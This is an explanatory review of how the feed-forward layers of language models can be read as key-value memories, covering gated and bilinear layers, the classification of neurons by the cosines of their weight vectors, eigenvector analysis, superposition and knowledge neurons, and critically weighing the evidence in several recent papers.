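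Other researchers use the product as a single number instead of choosing between the two input vectors. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, define a neuron's "key activation" as f(g_i · x)(u_i · x). *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does the same for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, where it takes the input to the down projection as the neurons' activations. It sets these activations to zero to test whether the neurons affect the output.

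ROME's rank-one update applies unchanged to the down projection of a gated layer, because the layer's output is still V times the activation key and the derivation does not depend on how the layer computes that key. As in a two-matrix layer, the formula does not apply to the input matrices.

Signed coefficients should make activation keys overlap less. In a ReLU layer, even the keys of unrelated inputs overlap because no entry can be negative. If a gated neuron's two readings were independent normal variables with mean zero, positive and negative coefficients would balance and the average cosine between keys would be zero. The balance is incomplete in real gated layers, since the activation keys of Llama 3 still share the component that Park and colleagues removed.

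The product convention also has a drawback, because it leaves no single vector in the stream's space to compare with an input to predict the coefficient. A coefficient of 1.76 can come from readings of 2 and 1, 1 and 2.41, or −1 and −6.55, with the gate reading first in each pair. The activation key therefore shows how much of each value the layer used, but it doesn't show which pattern led the layer to use that amount.

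Experiments by Liu and colleagues show how much information the sign of a coefficient can hold. They added each candidate answer to a multiple-choice question and compared a neuron's coefficient at the last token across the candidates. Some neurons tended to have their highest coefficient for the correct answer, and others their lowest. Most neurons did no better than chance, but Liu and colleagues cite a single-neuron accuracy of 35.1% on QASC, a set of eight-option science questions where guessing would give 12.5%.

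Neurons of both types lie mainly in the middle and final layers, in similar proportions, which Liu and colleagues take to suggest that the two patterns complement each other. A simpler explanation is that the signs of u_i and v_i are a matter of convention. Flipping both turns a neuron that is highest for correct answers into one that is lowest, without changing the model, so there is little reason to expect the two types to be distributed differently.

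The coefficients distinguished correct from incorrect answers only within a question. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions, the best neuron's coefficients for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily when pooled across questions, because their range differed from question to question. The top tokens of these values also had no visible connection to truth. Liu and colleagues suggest that gating may make values harder to interpret than in GPT-2, but they did not test this, and about half of GPT-2's values had no identifiable meaning either.

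### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze studied the relation between what a gated neuron reads and what it writes. They compared the directions of the neuron's three weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

The simplest case is an ungated neuron, which has one key. If the value points along the key, the neuron adds more of what it detected (enrichment). If the value points the opposite way, the neuron removes what it detected (depletion). If the value is at right angles to the key, the neuron writes something unrelated to what it read.

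A gated neuron has two input vectors, g_i and u_i, and an output vector, v_i. Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons into six classes by the cosine between u_i and v_i and the absolute value of the cosine between g_i and v_i. The sign of the second cosine doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both u_i and v_i reverses it without changing what the neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value is above 0.5.

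The table illustrates each class with a neuron whose vectors involve two directions. The "review" direction makes "review" a likely next token, and the other indicates that a verb should come next. The shares are for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 feed-forward neurons.

| Class | cos(u, v) | Size of cos(g, v) | What a typical neuron does when its gate is open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | Detects "review" and adds more of it | 0.1% |
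| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | Strengthens any signal for or against "review", provided a verb is expected | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | Detects "review" and removes some of it | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | Weakens any signal for or against "review", provided a verb is expected | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near 0 | above 0.5 | Detects "review", then adds or subtracts it depending on how strongly a verb is expected | 6.8% |
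| Orthogonal output | near 0 | below 0.5 | Writes a direction that neither input vector detects | 54.6% |

They calculated the cosines for every neuron in the twelve models, which have between 0.5 and 9 billion weights each. This takes less than a minute per model because it doesn't require running the model on any text. In Llama 3.2 3B, about 25% of the neurons write along a direction that they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about 50% do. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class.

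The pattern across layers is similar in all twelve models. The median cosine between the up vector and the value is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. Conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers. In the late layers, the few neurons that write along a direction they read are often depletion or proportional change neurons. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in the middle-to-late layers.

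Gerstner and Schütze connect this with earlier work on factual recall, in which early layers add related information to the vector for a subject. An enrichment neuron could supply part of this information. In the last layers, depletion neurons could remove attributes that are not needed to predict the next token. They planned to test both hypotheses by switching neurons off.

The cosines fall well short of 1, even in the large cluster of conditional enrichment neurons, and this matters for the memory reading. At a cosine of 0.6, 64% of the value's squared length is at right angles to the up vector, so the neuron doesn't simply copy its input back. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin", which is close to what we would expect from a memory that maps a key to an associated value. But their measurement would give the same result for a neuron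 that adds an unrelated direction to a partial copy of its input.

The layer pattern differs from those found in ungated models. In OPT, which uses ReLU, Voita and colleagues found neurons in early layers that detect particular tokens and lower those tokens' scores. In GPT-2, which uses GELU, neurons with values opposed to their keys are also mostly in earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure. That may be right, but the models also differ in training data, size and age, and nobody has compared two models that differ only in their feed-forward layers.

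### Double checking

In most of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze studied, the gate vector and the up vector are nearly at right angles. Such a neuron doesn't necessarily combine two unrelated conditions, like the one in the example of "review" and an expected verb. It can also check for the same concept with both vectors, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. This is possible because two vectors at right angles can both resemble a third. If g = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and a concept has the direction c = (1, 1), then g and u have a cosine of 0 with each other and about 0.71 with c.

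They argue that using two different input vectors makes detection more precise. If both vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would have a clearly positive coefficient for every input with a positive first coordinate, which is half the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), it has one only when both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. This could explain why conditional enrichment neurons are much more common than plain enrichment neurons.

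The argument for double checking considers only positive coefficients. For the input (2, 2), the double-checking neuron's coefficient is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52. For (2, −2), where the first check succeeds and the second fails, it is −3.52, so the neuron subtracts its value just as strongly. Double checking narrows the region in which the neuron adds its value, but it also creates one in which the neuron subtracts it.

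A cosine near zero between the input vectors is not enough to show double checking, because unrelated vectors are also nearly at right angles in high dimensions. Two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Double checking also requires that both vectors respond to the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze showed for selected neurons by reading tokens and texts.

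They describe three of their six main case studies as double checking:

- Neuron 9766 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B promotes "well" and is most active after "Oh", in a text that continues with "well".
- Neuron 10900 in layer 29 promotes "these" where the text is about the present, as in "these days". Both of its input vectors check that "these" is absent and that words like "today" are likely.
- Neuron 4180 in layer 29 promotes "there". Its strongest example is "here or", which continues with "there".

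Only the neuron for "there" has input vectors that are close to orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.03. For the other two neurons the cosines are 0.48 and 0.50, so each neuron's two input vectors point in partly similar directions, and it is less surprising that both respond to the same concept. These three neurons show that double checking occurs, but not how common it is.

### What the weights leave out

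The 0.5 threshold divides a continuous range of cosines. Neuron 10900 is classed as a conditional depletion neuron because the cosine between its gate vector and its value has a size of 0.4992. With a size of 0.5, it would have been a plain depletion neuron. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the boundary between the conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary, and they also plot the full range of cosines.

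The threshold also makes the orthogonal output class broader than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.3 counts as near zero, although it is almost twenty times the typical value for random vectors in OLMo-7B. The plots show no cluster of neurons around zero. Many neurons in this class belong to clusters on one side of zero, so they too write partly along a direction they read. The 54.6% in the table is best understood as the share of neurons below a cut-off.

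For their case studies, Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons that strongly promote or suppress a small set of tokens, because these are easier to interpret. Such neurons are rare and mostly in the last layers, so the case studies provide little evidence about the early-middle layers, where conditional enrichment dominates.

The greatest limitation is that weights do not show which inputs a neuron receives. For example, neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B is a depletion neuron: its value favours "again", while its gate and up vectors both point away from "again". The two input vectors are similar (cosine 0.72), so one would expect their readings to usually have the same sign, making the coefficient positive.

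In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of text and recorded each neuron's activity separately for the four sign combinations of the gate and up readings. For neuron 9634, the gate reading was positive and the up reading negative in 67.7% of cases, so the neuron mostly subtracts its value. In these cases the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze suggested in 2025 that the neuron may make "again" less likely, which would keep it from competing with similar words.

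Both readings were negative in 17.3% of cases, and only these cases had an obvious connection with "again". The strongest examples included the token "once", which "again" often follows. Here the stream already favours "again", which makes both readings negative. The gate reading is only slightly below zero, so Swish returns a small negative number. Multiplying this by the negative up reading gives a positive product, so the neuron adds more "again". The neuron is classified by its weights as removing what it detects, but it strengthens "again" in the texts where that token is most likely.

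A search for the highest coefficients would have missed this, because the largest positive ones come from texts where both readings are positive, and those texts had no clear pattern. The effect would not exist with ReLU as the gate function. Gerstner and Schütze believe this is the first demonstration that Swish's negative values matter for how a language model works, although it concerns one neuron and they did not measure that neuron's effect by switching it off.

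The two papers describe this neuron with opposite signs, and both descriptions are correct. Its value points away from "again" in the 2025 paper and toward it in the 2026 paper, where the up vector is also flipped to match.

In the recorded activity, neurons whose gates were open more often tended to have a lower cosine between their up vector and their value. Enrichment neurons thus tend to open their gates less often than depletion neurons, which is consistent with enrichment neurons having more selective keys but could have other causes.

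### Does the gate need to measure strength?

When the gate reading is large and positive, Swish is close to the reading itself, so the coefficient keeps growing as the match gets stronger. A reader who takes the gate vector as the key may see the coefficient as a measure of how strongly a pattern is present. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) tests whether language models need this growth.

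MemGLU, the function that replaces Swish, is c · tanh(z) · sech(z), where sech(z) is 1/cosh(z) and the constant c scales the output to match the typical size of Swish's before training. (The "Mem" refers to the memristor, an electronic component whose equations inspired the function, and not to memory in a language model.) The function peaks at z = 0.88 and then falls back toward zero, so a very strong match has almost no effect. Its minimum in the larger model is about −0.35, close to Swish's −0.28, so the two functions differ mainly at large positive z.

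Ge and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with MemGLU and one with SwiGLU, at sizes of 9 million and 30 million weights, using three random seeds for each size. The two models in each pair started from the same weights and were trained on the same text in the same order. The final loss with MemGLU was 0.11% lower than with SwiGLU at the smaller size and 0.12% higher at the larger size. At each size, the difference was in the same direction for all three seeds.

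They also changed the gate in trained SwiGLU models. Setting Swish to zero for readings above 0.88 raised the larger model's loss from 3.55 to about 4.51, while capping Swish at its value for a reading of 0.88 raised the loss by only 0.12. In that model, 5.0% of gate readings were above 0.88, but they accounted for 54.9% of the total squared size of the coefficients. In the MemGLU model of the same size, 4.0% were above 0.88, and they accounted for only 8.6%.

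The trained SwiGLU models relied heavily on strong matches, but models that could not do so learned to predict text almost as well. The damage from changing a trained model therefore shows which features that model uses, but not whether language models need them. The proportional response to strong matches seems to be one of several workable designs, at least at this scale.

The small scale of these experiments is a serious limit. The smaller models ended with a loss of 5.73 (a perplexity of about 307), so they had learned little. The larger ones reached a perplexity of about 35 but are still more than 200 times smaller than OLMo-7B. Limiting the gate after training did about four times as much damage at 30 million weights as at 9 million, so larger models may rely even more on strong matches. It is untested whether they too could learn to do without them.

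## Bilinear layers and quadratic keys

A gated neuron's two input vectors play different roles only because the activation function f acts on one of them. A bilinear layer drops f, which leaves

y = Σ_i (g_i · x)(u_i · x) v_i.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, traces these layers to a 2007 language-modelling paper by Mnih and Hinton and to Dauphin's gated linear unit. Sharkey argues, without experiments, that bilinear layers are much easier to analyse than layers with an activation function, because linear algebra describes them completely.

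### One neuron as a quadratic form

The product (g · x)(u · x) equals xᵀ(g uᵀ)x, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries, which mathematicians call a quadratic form. Since x_j x_k is the same as x_k x_j, only the combined weight of each pair matters. One can therefore replace g uᵀ with the symmetric matrix

S = (g uᵀ + u gᵀ)/2

without changing the coefficient for any input.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. S has at most two nonzero eigenvalues:

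λ₊ = (g · u + |g||u|)/2 and λ₋ = (g · u − |g||u|)/2.

To find the eigenvectors, scale g and u to length one and take their sum and their difference. If p and q are these two directions, each with length one, then

(g · x)(u · x) = λ₊(p · x)² + λ₋(q · x)².

The absolute value of g · u is at most |g||u|, so λ₊ is never negative and λ₋ is never positive. For g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the coefficient x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. The neuron adds its value when the input is closer to the line through the origin and (1, 1), and subtracts it when the input is closer to the line through the origin and (1, −1).

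Swapping g and u changes nothing, so neither can be called the gate or the key. The key is a pair of directions, written either as g and u or as p and q.

A bilinear layer without biases also gives the same output for x and −x, because the squares stay the same. In the example, (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give a coefficient of 4, while a SwiGLU neuron with the same vectors gives 3.52 and 0.48. A bilinear neuron's trigger examples can therefore come from opposite ends of one direction, and the two groups of texts may have nothing in common.

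Biases break this symmetry. Expanding the product gives

(g · x + b)(u · x + c) = (g · x)(u · x) + c(g · x) + b(u · x) + bc,

and the two middle terms change sign with x. The same analysis still works if one appends a constant 1 to the input and the biases to the weight vectors.

### Keys for a chosen output

For the whole layer, entry a of the output is

y_a = Σ_{j,k} B_{ajk} x_j x_k, with B_{ajk} = Σ_i v_{i,a}(g_{i,j}u_{i,k} + u_{i,j}g_{i,k})/2.

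B is a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with one index for the output and two for the input. For a stream of 512 numbers, B has about 134 million entries, while a layer with 2,048 neurons has about 3 million weights.

Sharkey points out that when the input to a bilinear layer combines several features, the output is a sum of terms that each depend on at most two of them. For the input a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, there is a term for d₁ with itself, a term for d₂ with itself, and the terms for the two together. In a ReLU layer, whether a neuron is active depends on all the features together, and that dependence does not split into pairs.

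Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used the tensor to find keys for a chosen output. They pick a direction w in the output space, such as the output vector of a token. The amount that the layer writes along w is

w · y = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ_i (w · v_i) S_i.

Q is symmetric, so it has d orthonormal eigenvectors e_m with real eigenvalues λ_m, and

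w · y = Σ_m λ_m (e_m · x)².

Each eigenvector acts as a key for w. An input along e_m, in either direction, raises the output along w if λ_m is positive and lowers it if λ_m is negative. This decomposition of the layer's computation is exact, and finding the eigenvectors requires no text.

Suppose one neuron has g = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and value (4, 1), and another has g = u = (1, 0) and value (3, 0). The first output entry is 4x₁x₂ + 3x₁², so Q has rows (3, 2) and (2, 0). Its eigenvalues are 4 and −1, with eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, −2). Neither direction matches an input vector of either neuron. The second output entry is x₁x₂, whose eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the keys depend on the output entry.

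The per-neuron reading starts from the key and then reads the value, whereas the bilinear analysis starts from an output and looks for the inputs that produce it. This avoids having to interpret a value on its own, but it requires knowing which output directions to study. In a shallow network, the output vectors of the classes or tokens are enough. For deeper networks, Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. Those directions depend on the autoencoder's training data, so the analysis no longer rests on the weights alone.

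### What the eigenvectors showed

The clearest results come from a network with a single bilinear layer that classifies handwritten digits. The top positive eigenvector for each digit resembled the whole digit or one of its strokes. For the digit 5, the first two detected the horizontal top stroke in different positions. Negative eigenvectors mostly responded to strokes that rule the digit out. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 with each other, depending on model size.

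In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a model with 300 dimensions and lost less than 1% in accuracy.

Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors affect the output by adding patterns built from them to the images. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so a pattern along one can activate several. To correct for this, the team used the pseudoinverse, which also corrects for overlapping keys in a linear associative memory. A pattern built for the digit 3 reduced accuracy more than shuffled copies of it did, and the network more often mistook other digits for a 3.

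Eigenvectors are harder to interpret in language models. The earlier paper examined a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The output direction was the vector for "swim" minus the average vector for nine other verbs, because without the subtraction the eigenvectors picked up grammar that applies to any verb. One positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and a negative one to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. A strong negative eigenvector lowered the output for "swim" after words related to swimming. Pearce and colleagues suggest that it cancels a simpler prediction already in the residual stream. The top positive eigenvector responded to both the words "love to" and putting on clothes, the second of which fits "swimsuit".

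In a six-layer TinyStories model, Pearce and colleagues studied a feature that raises words such as "good" after negations such as "not". Its matrix Q had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An input feature that favours "bad" activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector contributes more. A single neuron with |g||u| = 1.28 and a cosine of −0.03 between g and u would have the same two eigenvalues, so the circuit works much like one bilinear neuron that detects two unrelated conditions. Activations computed from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activations, and 0.76 when the activations were large. The researchers say they chose this example because it was clear.

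They also tested features more broadly in three language models, the largest with 335 million weights. For most features, predictions from two eigenvectors correlated above 0.75 with the feature's activation. They computed this correlation only on inputs where the feature was active, so it gives little evidence about whether the eigenvectors would wrongly predict activity on other inputs.

The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one test, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Pearce and colleagues see this as a sign of convergence. But it also means that two autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, can give very different impressions of how simple a layer's keys are.

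Eigenvectors are also limited as keys because those for one output are always at right angles to each other, while meaningful patterns need not be. A pattern can therefore be split across several eigenvectors, and one eigenvector can combine several patterns, as the "swim" example shows.

### The cost of dropping the activation function

According to Sharkey, Shazeer found in 2020 that bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU and GELU layers of equal size, but slightly worse than SwiGLU, in models of about 120 million weights. Pearce and colleagues measured the gap on a six-layer TinyStories transformer with about 30 million weights. The table gives the loss, where lower is better.

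| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of text | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training text. The gap nearly vanished at equal training time because the bilinear layer takes less computation, though faster software for the gated layers could restore the gap. The models were small and trained on simple stories, so these results are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

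Stacking bilinear layers seems to lower accuracy somewhat more. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to four bilinear layers to read photographed house numbers. Accuracy rose with depth from 83.8% to 86.5%, while that of ReLU networks rose from 85.7% to 88.0%. The bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 points behind at every depth, although the paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal. In the three-layer network, the researchers could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Interactions with the constant input (the bias) made up about 90% of the size of the first two layers' tensors, so those layers were nearly linear. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits.

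### Approximating other layers by bilinear ones

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that deployed models still use gated layers, so obtaining a bilinear model means training one from scratch. Two possible alternatives are converting a trained model by further training and approximating its layers with quadratic functions.

A SwiGLU layer can be converted to a bilinear one using a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter β, z/(1 + e^(−βz)). At β = 1 this is the usual Swish function, and at β = 0 it is z/2, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion weights, and continued training it on web text.

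| Model | Further training | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU kept | 105 million tokens | 2.294 |
| Made bilinear | 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Made bilinear | 500 million tokens | 2.354 |

The original model's loss is highest because it was trained on a different mix of text, so the fair comparison is with the SwiGLU model after further training. That model had stopped improving at 105 million tokens, while the bilinear one was still improving at 500 million. In a later run with β gradually reduced to zero, the gap in loss was about 0.05 after 400 million tokens, a small amount of training next to TinyLlama's original 3 trillion. But the researchers warn that conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably, so keys found in the converted model are not necessarily keys of the original.

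The second approach leaves the model alone. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use an exact relation between the two kinds of layer. Swish splits into two parts,

Swish(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2),

where the first part changes sign with z and the second does not. Let F be a SwiGLU layer without biases. When one adds F(x) and F(−x), the tanh parts cancel, which leaves

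F(x) + F(−x) = Σ_i (g_i · x)(u_i · x) v_i.

The right-hand side is the bilinear layer with the same weights. For readings of 2 and 1, the SwiGLU coefficients at x and −x are 1.76 and 0.24, which add up to 2.

Half the bilinear layer approximates F(x) itself well only when the gate readings are near zero. There the tanh part is tiny, so the product of the two readings dominates, as *ParGLU* (2026) also observes. At a gate reading of z = 0.1, Swish is 0.052 and z/2 is 0.05. At z = 2 they are 1.76 and 1, and at z = −2 they are −0.24 and −1. The SwiGLU models that Ge and colleagues trained relied heavily on large gate readings, where the approximation is poor.

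One can also fit a quadratic function to a layer instead of reusing its weights. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived formulas for the linear and quadratic functions closest to an ordinary or gated layer, assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. They tested the formulas on a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classifies handwritten digits. On artificial inputs drawn from a mixture that imitates the digits, the quadratic function explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The exact quadratic solution for this mixture required too much computation, so they started from a simpler solution and improved it by gradient descent.

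A transformer's feed-forward layers are much harder to approximate. A quadratic approximation needs a coefficient for each combination of an output and a pair of inputs, and Belrose and Rigg consider quadratics the highest degree that is practical at that scale. If the best quadratic fits poorly, their method alone offers no better approximation. Residual streams also may not resemble a mixture of normal distributions as closely as images of digits do. It is therefore still unknown whether the feed-forward layers of a trained language model are close to quadratic.

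### Different neurons, same layer

Without the activation function, different sets of neurons can also compute the same function. Take two bilinear neurons, one with g = u = (1, 0) and value v, the other with g = u = (0, 1) and value −v. Together they add (x₁² − x₂²)v to the residual stream. A single neuron with g = (1, 1), u = (1, −1) and value v adds the same vector, because (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The function therefore has two descriptions, one with two memory entries that each have their own key, and one with a single entry whose g and u both read both coordinates. With Swish on the gate, the two versions compute different functions.

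Conversely, any bilinear neuron can be split into two neurons, one with p as both input vectors and value λ₊v, the other with q as both input vectors and value λ₋v. The output depends only on the symmetrised tensor B, and many sets of neurons produce the same B. An activation function prevents such replacements because it acts on each neuron's dot product separately, which makes the neurons what Pearce and colleagues call a "privileged basis".

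A tensor's shortest decomposition can be unique apart from order and scale, so the neurons that training found may be the only set of their size that gives B. But the neurons in a shortest decomposition aren't necessarily meaningful, and the eigenvectors for an output are the same for any set of neurons that gives B.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* to measure how similar two networks are. Their measure compares the networks' symmetrised tensors, so it gives the same score whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or many. They tested it on a digit classifier trained to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The change barely showed in the classifier's outputs on ordinary images, but the measure detected it and traced it to the 9. The method requires bilinear or similar layers throughout the network.

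Experiments with learned decompositions give similar results. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that bilinear autoencoders trained on a language model's activations recover a stable subspace of inputs even though their individual components differ.

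## Neurons, groups of neurons and directions as entries

The same bilinear layer can be written with different sets of neurons, so it has no single list of entries. An activation function fixes the set of neurons, but each neuron still need not store exactly one thing. Meng and colleagues pointed out that the two main readings of the feed-forward layer use different units of storage, contrasting their associative memory with Geva and colleagues' per-neuron view.

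| | Per-neuron reading | Associative-memory reading |
|---|---|---|
| Key | The input weights k_i of one neuron | The activation key f(Kx), with one coefficient per neuron |
| Where the key is | In a row of the first matrix, the same for every input | Nowhere in the weights; the layer computes it from each input |
| Value | The column v_i of the second matrix | The layer's whole output, V f(Kx) |
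| Where the value is | In one column | Spread over the columns of all active neurons |
| Entries that fit | One per neuron | One per neuron for exact recall, many more if the right value only has to score highest |

The readings agree if each input activates exactly one neuron, because the activation key then has a single nonzero number and the second matrix returns a multiple of that neuron's value. Real layers usually have dozens to thousands of neurons active at once, so the readings give different numbers of entries. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons and therefore 6,400 entries in the per-neuron reading. Its second matrix has about 10 million weights, and in Nichani and colleagues' theory capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the associative-memory reading allows many more entries.

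### Coordinates and the activation function

Nothing in the second matrix alone singles out the neurons. For any invertible matrix R with one row and one column per neuron,

V f(Kx) = (V R⁻¹)(R f(Kx)).

The right-hand side describes the same layer with new activation keys, R f(Kx), and a new second matrix, V R⁻¹, whose columns are mixtures of the old values. ROME gives the same edited layer in either description. The effect of an edit on an activation key k depends on k* · C⁻¹k, and if R multiplies every key, this number becomes

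(Rk*)ᵀ(RCRᵀ)⁻¹(Rk) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k,

which is what it was before. A successful ROME edit is therefore no evidence that neurons are the right units, and none that they are the wrong ones.

The activation function distinguishes individual neurons from other directions because it acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have dot products (2, −1), ReLU turns these into (2, 0). Rotating the coordinates, which replaces a pair (a, b) with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, then gives (1.41, 1.41). But rotating the dot products before applying ReLU gives (0.71, 2.12), so a layer with neurons along the rotated directions would compute something else. With ReLU, the order makes no difference for any input only when the change of coordinates just reorders the neurons or multiplies them by positive numbers.

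In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) contrast such privileged coordinates with those of the residual stream. Multiplying the stream by an invertible matrix and undoing this in the weights that read it would give an identical model, at least ignoring layer normalisation. They stress that privileged coordinates make meaningful directions more likely to line up with single neurons but don't guarantee it.

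### Superposition

The same paper describes a pressure in the opposite direction. Elhage and colleagues use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, and they think of each feature as a direction in activation space. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. A network that tolerates some interference between features can therefore represent more of them than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

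Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

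The pentagon arrangement works only if features that are not neighbours are rarely present together. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and directions that are not neighbours have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is present with strength 1, ReLU removes the negative readings and leaves false readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU would remove those as well, but would also lower the true reading to 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are both present with strength 1, then before any subtraction each gets a reading of 0.19 and the absent feature between them gets 0.62.

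If a feed-forward layer used superposition, a single neuron would be the wrong unit to treat as an entry. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each of six topics activates a different pair of them with coefficients of 1. Each neuron is then active on three topics. An annotator who read its trigger examples would find three unrelated patterns, and its value would contribute to three unrelated outputs. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The pair of active neurons identifies the topic, and a layer with 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million pairs.

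Pairs cannot have arbitrary outputs, though. In the four-neuron layer, the output for neurons 1 and 2 plus the output for neurons 3 and 4 always equals the output for 1 and 3 plus the output for 2 and 4. This is the same limit that applies to exact recall, since four neurons allow only four independent activation keys. The constraint matters little if a model only needs the right token to score highest, so superposition is hardly a problem for the associative-memory reading, although it is one for the per-neuron reading.

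It is less certain how common superposition is in language models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues by the pigeonhole principle that if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features. Whether there are more features than neurons depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if a small number of features happen to lie across several neurons. Elhage and colleagues also consider it very unclear how much of what they found in toy networks applies to real ones.

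### Knowledge neurons

Between one neuron per entry and a whole layer per entry lies the possibility that a few neurons hold each fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for such groups in a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. They gave it sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored every neuron by

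Attr = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα.

Here a is the neuron's coefficient on the prompt, P(z) is the probability of the right answer when the coefficient is set to z, and P′ is the derivative of P. As the formula is written, only one neuron changes at a time, so the integral equals P(a) − P(0). The score is therefore how much switching that neuron off lowers the probability of the right answer. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.

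For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that had at least 20% of the highest attribution score. It then kept only those that passed for at least 70% of the different wordings of the same fact, and raised or lowered the 70% threshold for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The resulting average of 4.13 neurons per fact is not evidence of how few neurons a fact needs, because the paper adjusted the threshold to put the average in that range.

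Setting the coefficients of the neurons selected for a fact to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen for their large coefficients had almost no effect in either test. The search selects neurons by the effect of switching them off, which nearly guarantees the fall but not the rise. Dai and colleagues also collected web texts about 27,738 facts. The selected neurons' average coefficient was 0.485 on texts that contained both the subject and the answer (with the answer hidden), 0.019 on texts with the subject alone, and −0.018 on random texts.

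However, the groups don't seem to be specific to one fact. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they didn't. The neurons for Ireland and Dublin had high coefficients on a sentence that called Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and low ones on a sentence that praised Dublin as a destination. Some of these neurons may therefore respond to the relation "capital of" in general.

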